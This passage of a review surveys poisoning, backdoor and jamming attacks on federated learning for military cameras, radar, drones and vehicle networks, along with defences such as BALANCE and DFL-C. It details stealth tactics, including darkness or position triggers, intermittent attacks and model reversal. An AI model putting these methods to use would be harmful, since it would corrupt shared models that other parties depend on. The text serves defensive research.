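*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) used data closer to what a border camera would record. Its 1,900 videos came from real surveillance, and half showed incidents such as assaults, robberies and accidents. Four simulated agencies, each holding the types of incident it would typically meet, trained a model to recognise incidents. The captured agency held the most data, 38% of the total. It labelled incidents in poorly lit scenes as normal, which made darkness the backdoor's trigger. The attack added nothing to the footage, and an intruder could activate the backdoor by waiting for night.

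The captured agency also sent changes only to the parameters that training altered least, because honest nodes would be less likely to overwrite them. When the agency attacked plain averaging in only some rounds, the model at its worst classified 57% of dark incidents as normal, while overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Continuous attacks raised that share to 77% but lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, enough to attract attention. After the intermittent attacks ended, the miss rate still exceeded 25% in an average of 336 later rounds.

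That persistence is hard to interpret because any model misses some incidents in the dark, and Kaur and colleagues don't give the miss rate before the attack as a number. If it was already close to 20%, much of the apparent backdoor was ordinary error. They also didn't test any robust aggregation method, only plain averaging and a variant that keeps each node's model close to the shared one. The variant reduced the peak only slightly, to 54%.

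### Border cameras and naval radar

There appears to be no published poisoning test on a federation of border cameras or of naval surveillance radars. Plain averaging is probably vulnerable in both, because the weakness comes from the way the server combines numbers and has appeared in tests with digits, photographs, SAR images and video. Both would probably also need to be tested for backdoors separately from overall accuracy. The success rates measured in earlier tests don't apply to these networks, since they depend on the number of nodes, how many take part in each round and how much data they hold.

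A fixed camera films the same background for years, so its images differ consistently from those of other cameras. Garg and colleagues distributed their images randomly among the cars, which removed such differences, and Kaur and colleagues divided their videos by type of incident. Neither study shows whether a robust rule would reject an honest camera because of its view. A boat several kilometres away may also occupy too few pixels for a small painted mark to be visible, whereas darkness or haze would affect the whole picture.

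A naval surveillance radar differs even more from SAR. It sweeps the horizon and typically shows a distant vessel as a small blob, which it follows from one sweep to the next. A trigger might have to be a movement or a sequence of echoes instead of a pattern within one image. Reflections from waves also change with the wind, so a defence tuned to the speckle in SAR images would need retuning and retesting.

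A navy could run a first test with its own ships. It could record known vessels with several radars, keep each radar's data on a separate node, and give one node false labels for a rare class. The test would measure how much honest updates differ between real radars, which none of the simulations could do.

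## From 2023: Vehicles, drones and ships without a constant link to a server

Nearly all the training described so far needs a server that the nodes can reach in every round. A ship keeping radio silence or a drone behind a ridge may have no such link, but it may still be able to reach other ships or drones nearby. In serverless federated learning, also called decentralised or distributed, each node sends its model directly to the nodes within range and combines the models it receives with its own:

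$$w_i \leftarrow \alpha\,w_i + (1-\alpha)\,\text{AGG}\{w_j : j \in \mathcal{N}_i\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours, AGG is any aggregation rule, and $\alpha$ is the weight the node gives to its own model. In the simplest version, a node averages its own model and its neighbours' models with equal weight.

Suppose four patrol boats sail in a line and each can reach only the boats next to it. Training on the first boat raises a parameter by 1, and the other boats leave it unchanged. After each boat averages its parameter with its neighbours' once, the second boat's parameter has risen by 0.33. The change reaches the third boat in the second exchange, raising its parameter by 0.11, and the fourth boat in the third exchange, raising its parameter by 0.06. If the boats keep averaging without further training, all four settle at an increase of 0.2. If the change starts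 on one of the middle boats, they settle at an increase of 0.3, so an enemy gains more influence by capturing a well-connected boat.

This arrangement suits contested communications because training can continue when any one machine fails, and a neighbour is usually easier to reach than a distant headquarters. Virginia Tech calls the loss of the server the most challenging scenario in its project for the US Navy, and one of the project's four parts addresses it.

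### Jamming and late updates

A jammer can damage a shared model without sending false updates. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022), funded by the US Army, simulated ten radio sensors and a server that learned to tell two kinds of signal apart. Accuracy was 94.4% without jamming. It fell to 84.8% at worst when the jammer blocked one sensor's transmissions to the server, and could fall to 63.1% when it blocked the server's transmissions to one sensor.

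The second attack did more damage because the jammed sensor kept training its outdated model and the server kept averaging that model with the others. When the jammer blocked the same sensor's outgoing transmissions instead, accuracy was 93.6%. Accuracy would therefore have been much higher if the server had ignored the sensor until the sensor received the current model.

A late update causes a similar problem, because the node computed it from a model that the others have since changed. Suppose a shared parameter is 0.50 when ten drones, each with a weight of a tenth, lose contact. Each drone's training raises its copy to 0.60, and the nodes still in contact raise the shared value to 0.60. If the server adds the ten late changes when the drones return, the parameter overshoots to 0.70. A server can give old updates less weight, but this also reduces the influence of honest nodes with poor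 links.

Without a server, jamming can split the network into groups that no longer learn from each other. In *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek (2023) simulated 20 randomly placed sensors with a similar task, for which guessing is right 50% of the time. They jammed about a quarter of the links.

| Jamming | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the worst node |
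|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| 10 two-way links, chosen at random | 94.8% | 54.7% |
| 10 two-way links, chosen for effect | 89.7% | 54.7% |
| Two short-range jammers, placed at random | 93.0% | 87.5% |
| Two short-range jammers, placed for effect | 77% | 51% |
| All links | 72.0% | 50.0% |

The average can hide a node that has learned nothing, as in the second row. The short-range jammers did the most damage because they blocked only reception. With the same effort, they could block 20 one-way links instead of ten two-way ones, which left more nodes without any incoming models.

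Larger networks have more alternative routes. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 vehicles that learned to recognise malicious radio messages. Average accuracy was 80% without jamming and barely changed when jamming cut off the ten vehicles with the most accurate models. It fell to 74% with 50 vehicles cut off and to 68% when every vehicle had to train alone. A vehicle's accuracy depended more on how many others it was connected to, directly or indirectly, than on how much data it had.

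### Small neighbourhoods

Without a central server, an enemy can no longer corrupt everything by capturing one machine, but each node has to judge its neighbours' models against far fewer others. Suppose four of 20 drones are captured. A server using the median could easily tolerate four false updates out of 20. If each drone instead hears five others at random, an honest drone has a 3.7% chance that at least three of them are captured. On average, 0.6 of the 16 honest drones would be in this position. An enemy can raise that chance by choosing which drones to capture or by jamming the links to honest neighbours.

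A captured node can also send different models to different neighbours, as in the Byzantine generals problem. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) points out that several methods for networks with changing links assume that nodes honestly report their connections. A malicious node could instead hide honest neighbours or invent links.

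### Poisoned vehicles in a simulated convoy

The same team of vehicle researchers tested targeted poisoning in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025). The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the work, and the paper lists convoy tracking among the military uses. The team again simulated 100 vehicles, 94 of them with data. The vehicles broadcast their position, speed and acceleration, and an attacker floods the network with messages. Each vehicle trains a small neural network to classify the messages it receives as malicious or benign, using 22 measurements per message. The neural network has about 7,100 parameters, so it takes up less than 30 kilobytes and could be sent over a slow link.

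In the simpler attack, the attacker labels malicious messages as "benign" in some vehicles' training data. A vehicle training alone missed 23% of malicious messages without an attack, 54% when half of the malicious messages in its training data were mislabeled, and 100% when all of them were. The table shows the average share missed when the vehicles trained together. The attacker poisoned vehicles in the largest connected groups.

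| Poisoned vehicles | Half of the malicious messages relabelled | All relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 48% | 56% |
| 47 | 58% | 70% |
| 70 | 69% | 84% |

Demir and colleagues also chose vehicles by their number of neighbours, but two rows of those results contain probabilities that add up to more than one. They do not report the miss rate without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the 48% miss rate is due to poisoning.

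The other attack is a backdoor triggered by a reported position. The attacker changes the position in some malicious training messages to a chosen point and labels them benign, so the model learns to classify any message from that point as benign. Vehicles report their own positions, as ships do on AIS, so the attacker can activate the backdoor later just by reporting a false position.

When an attacker poisoned 3% of the data of a vehicle training alone, the vehicle accepted 83% of malicious messages with the trigger. With 10% poisoned, it accepted 94%. Its errors on ordinary messages hardly changed. When the vehicles trained together, the attack's average success rate was just over 20% with ten vehicles poisoned, and it reached 90% only with 70. Demir and colleagues conclude that training together makes the network substantially more resilient.

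That conclusion depends on which vehicles are counted. The single vehicle's figure describes a poisoned vehicle, while the network's figure is an average that includes vehicles the attacker never touched. If all 94 trained alone and behaved like the one tested, poisoning ten would give an average success rate of about 11%, and poisoning 70 would give about 70%. Joint training gave higher rates in both cases, so sharing models seems to weaken the backdoor in the poisoned vehicles but spread it to the others. This makes it harder to fool one particular vehicle but may help an attacker who wants to fool as many as possible.

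### Cleaning the training data

Demir and colleagues defend against false labels by looking for messages that resemble the wrong class. Their software condenses the 22 measurements into two numbers and sorts the messages into two clusters, one mostly malicious and one mostly benign. If a message labelled "benign" lies closer to the centre of the malicious cluster, the software removes it or corrects its label.

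With the boundary halfway between the centres, this caught 78% of the poisoned messages but also flagged 27% of the benign ones. (The paper calls these errors false negatives, but by its own definition they are false alarms.) The test set had 1,582 messages, 443 of them poisoned. If the rest were all benign, the software would have flagged about 350 poisoned messages and 310 benign ones, so nearly half of the messages it removed would have been benign. These figures assume that the defender knew the correct labels before the attack when placing the centres. Without those labels, the software raised more false alarms for the same number of poisoned messages caught. Even so, removing the flagged messages improved the detection of malicious ones by 23% on average.

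The defence against the backdoor looks for unusual positions. For each value $x$ it computes

$$a = \frac{|x - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of all values from their median. It removes values with $a$ above 2. Suppose seven messages report positions of 0, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 kilometres along a road, and the 0 is the trigger. The median is 5 and the MAD is 1, so the 0 scores 3.4 and the software removes it. All the others score about 1 or less. An honest scout vehicle more than 3 kilometres from the middle of the convoy would also lose its data.

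This defence improved detection by 39% on average. Demir and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, but if the values follow a normal distribution, about 5% of unpoisoned values exceed the limit by chance. They also applied the check to the position measurements, where they had put the trigger. An attacker could instead choose a trigger near the middle of the traffic or in another measurement.

Both defences run on the node before training. They could help if someone has corrupted a vehicle's sensors or stored data, but an enemy who controls the vehicle's software can switch them off.

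### An attack made for networks without a server

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DMPA*, designed an attack for serverless training. One of them works at armasuisse, Switzerland's defence procurement office. The captured nodes pool their honest models $U$, find the direction in which these models differ most strongly, and compute the part $P$ of the models that lies along it. They then send models based on

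$$U_{\text{new}} = -U + P,$$

which reverses everything the nodes have learned except for that part. The attackers need no information about the honest nodes.

In the main tests, four of ten nodes were malicious and the honest nodes' data were evenly spread. The nodes were all connected to each other, arranged in a ring, or linked through one central node. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10 photographs, the honest models' F1 score fell to 0.017 when all nodes were connected to each other, 0.08 in the ring and 0.21 with a central node. A model would score roughly 0.017 by giving every image the same class.

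Feng and colleagues write that their attack did the most damage in every case, but their results show this in only 26 of the 36 combinations of dataset, network and aggregation rule. In the other ten, the small shifts from *A Little Is Enough* or the Min-Max attack did more damage. The results also don't support a general claim that a ring protects its members by slowing the attack down. With the trimmed mean, *A Little Is Enough* left an F1 score of 0.65 when every node was connected but only 0.26 in the ring. However, training lasted only ten rounds, which may have put the ring at a disadvantage even without an attack.

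### Using one's own model as a reference

A node without a server always has one model it can trust, at least if its own sensor and software are sound. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, based a defence called BALANCE on this. Node $i$ accepts a neighbour's model $w_j$ only if

$$\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert \le \gamma\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\lVert w_i \rVert,$$

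where $t$ is the current round and $T$ the total number of rounds. With their settings, $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the allowed difference shrinks from 30% of the length of the node's own model to 11%, because honest models should grow more alike. The node then averages the accepted models and gives the result the same weight as its own model.

The main test had 20 nodes, four of them malicious. Each node had ten neighbours, and the nodes held very uneven sets of handwritten digits. Fang and colleagues reported the error of the worst honest node, because an average can hide a node that has failed. That error was 10% without an attack and at most 11% under seven attacks, one of them by an attacker who knew the rule and every honest model. A node training alone had an error of 29%, so cooperation was still worthwhile. With the median as the rule instead, the worst honest node's error reached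 66%.

Each node also had a 20% chance of losing contact in any round, in which case it kept training by itself. The error with BALANCE stayed at 12% or less. The error with the median was 24% without an attack and about 90% under six of the seven attacks. Missing neighbours evidently hurt a rule that relies on a majority far more than one that relies on the node's own model.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the honest nodes would still be connected to each other without the malicious ones. It does not cover a ship whose neighbours are all malicious, though if that ship rejected every false model, it would in effect be training alone. Decoys are harder to deal with, because a ship whose own radar has recorded one judges its neighbours' models against a faulty model of its own and may favour neighbours that recorded the same decoy.

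### Agreeing on one set of updates

With BALANCE, every node ends up with a slightly different model, so two ships may classify the same contact differently. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) presents DFL-C, a system designed to give all honest nodes the same model. The Office of Naval Research funds DFL-C, and two of its designers lead parts of Virginia Tech's project.

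All nodes start each round with the same model, train it and send their updates to everyone. Each node then forwards the updates it receives to all the others. An update counts as delivered only when enough nodes have forwarded the same version, and the nodes vote on which delivered updates to use. Every honest node then applies the same calculation to the same updates.

The method tolerates $F$ malicious nodes among $N$ if $N \ge 3F+1$, the limit that Lamport and colleagues found for unsigned messages. Ten drones can therefore include three captured ones, and a version of an update needs seven matching repeats to be accepted. If a captured drone sends two versions, the three captured drones can repeat both, but each version also needs four of the seven honest drones. Two versions would need eight honest drones, so at most one can be accepted. The limit applies here even though messages are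 authenticated, because they can be arbitrarily late and nobody can tell a captured drone that stays silent from an honest drone with a bad link.

At least seven updates enter the calculation and at most three of them are false, so the honest ones are always in the majority. DFL-C weights them by a trust score based on

$$q_i = \sqrt{C_i\,T_i},$$

where $C_i$ is high if an update is close to its nearest neighbours, as in Krum, and $T_i$ is high if the node's updates change little between rounds. A node whose update arrives too late loses 20% of its score instead of all of it. After five missed rounds it still has a third.

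Li and colleagues compared DFL-C with BALANCE on images of clothing. Ten nodes took part, some of them with false labels.

| Data | DFL-C: every node | BALANCE: average | BALANCE: worst and best node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 88.6% | 82% | 75% and 87% |
| Uneven | 79.2% | 71% | 57% and 81% |
| Very uneven | 68.3% | 55% | 35% and 69% |

DFL-C did better on average, and its advantage grew as the data became more uneven. However, the tests covered only contradictory updates, false labels and a simple backdoor. Small shifts that every captured node repeats in each round could score well on both closeness and steadiness. An uncompromised ship that sails into ice would score badly on steadiness, and Li and colleagues leave such sudden changes to future work.

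Agreement took tens of milliseconds for a small model and up to tens of seconds for large ones. This delay is negligible on a Raspberry Pi, where a round of training took one to four hours, but not on machines with graphics processors, where a round took only 3 to 10 seconds. The tests used at most 13 nodes, and traffic grows quickly as nodes are added.

Drones also have to stay in contact to reach agreement. If jamming divides ten drones into two groups of five, neither group can collect the seven updates it needs, and training stops until they reconnect. With BALANCE, both groups would keep training but their models would diverge, so a commander has to decide whether that is worse than a halt in training.

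Virginia Tech's plan for this part of the project relies on nearby nodes on a battlefield having similar views of their surroundings. This makes honest updates easier to recognise, but it doesn't help against a decoy that most of the nodes record.

### Drones and robots

Some tests have moved beyond a single simulated network on a laboratory computer. *Federated Learning-enabled Network Incident Anomaly Detection Optimization for Drone Swarms* (Kostage, Adepu and colleagues, 2025) used AERPAW, a US research platform for drones and wireless networks. Two to five mobile nodes followed planned flight paths while they learned to detect attacks on their network. One of them trained on false labels or noisy measurements. The best defence, which added manipulated examples to the training on purpose, reached 91.1% accuracy with 33% of the data poisoned.

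It also raised processor use by up to 233%. The platform couldn't monitor battery life during simulations, so the effect on flight time is unknown. The scenarios were emulated, the training data came from existing collections of attacks on internet-connected devices, and a fixed node combined the updates. The results are therefore better evidence of whether drone hardware can handle the extra work than of how serverless learning would perform in combat.

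A related master's thesis, *Improving resilience in federated learning against data poisoning and network disruption*, added attacks on the network connection. Its defences cut training delays from 426 to 180 seconds and kept accuracy above 95%, but they used an extra 4.2 gigabits per second of bandwidth, far more than a slow tactical link could provide.

Experiments with robot hardware have been similarly small. In one experiment, several Raspberry Pis running common robot software trained a digit classifier with a laptop as their server, and one Pi reversed its updates. With plain averaging, the classifier's final accuracy was 11%. A filter that dropped updates pointing in an unusual direction kept accuracy at about 90%, compared with 93% without an attack, and added about a minute to a 34-minute run. Reversed updates are among the easiest to detect, so the experiment mainly shows that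 a simple filter can run on cheap hardware.

### What armed forces have tried

Public information about military use comes mostly from the companies involved. According to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO*, NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, selected Scaleout in February 2025 for the FEDAIR (Federated Aerial Intelligence for Recon) project. Accelerators support development, so the selection does not mean that NATO has decided to deploy the product.

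Scaleout Systems' presentation *Sovereign Edge AI Software* describes the company's ground node as "tested in live exercises" with real drone video and federated training across several nodes. It also lists Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors under military uses, but does not explain what either did. It gives no accuracy figures, number of nodes or results under attack, so readers cannot compare these trials with the published experiments.

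Scaleout Systems also claims that a drone that loses its signal keeps learning and that its updates "merge automatically" when it reconnects. The presentation doesn't describe how the updates are merged, though the jamming experiments show why the method matters. The listed protections include encrypted links, signed models and a permanent record of every model version, none of which stops a captured drone from sending a false update. The company also offers a tool for simulating data poisoning and backdoors, again without published results.

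Engineers still treat the problem as unsolved. In 2026 IEEE AESS, an international society for aerospace and electronics engineers, invited proposals on five problems in aviation security. One was federated learning for drones that resists poisoning despite uneven data and limited bandwidth. The society offered up to four projects at most $25,000 each, with solutions due by 22 October 2026. That amount can pay for a prototype, but hardly for flight trials with several drones and a realistic opponent.

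No one appears to have publicly documented a poisoning attack on a federated learning system in military use. This is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because few seem to exist and armed forces might not notice a successful attack or might have little reason to publicise it.
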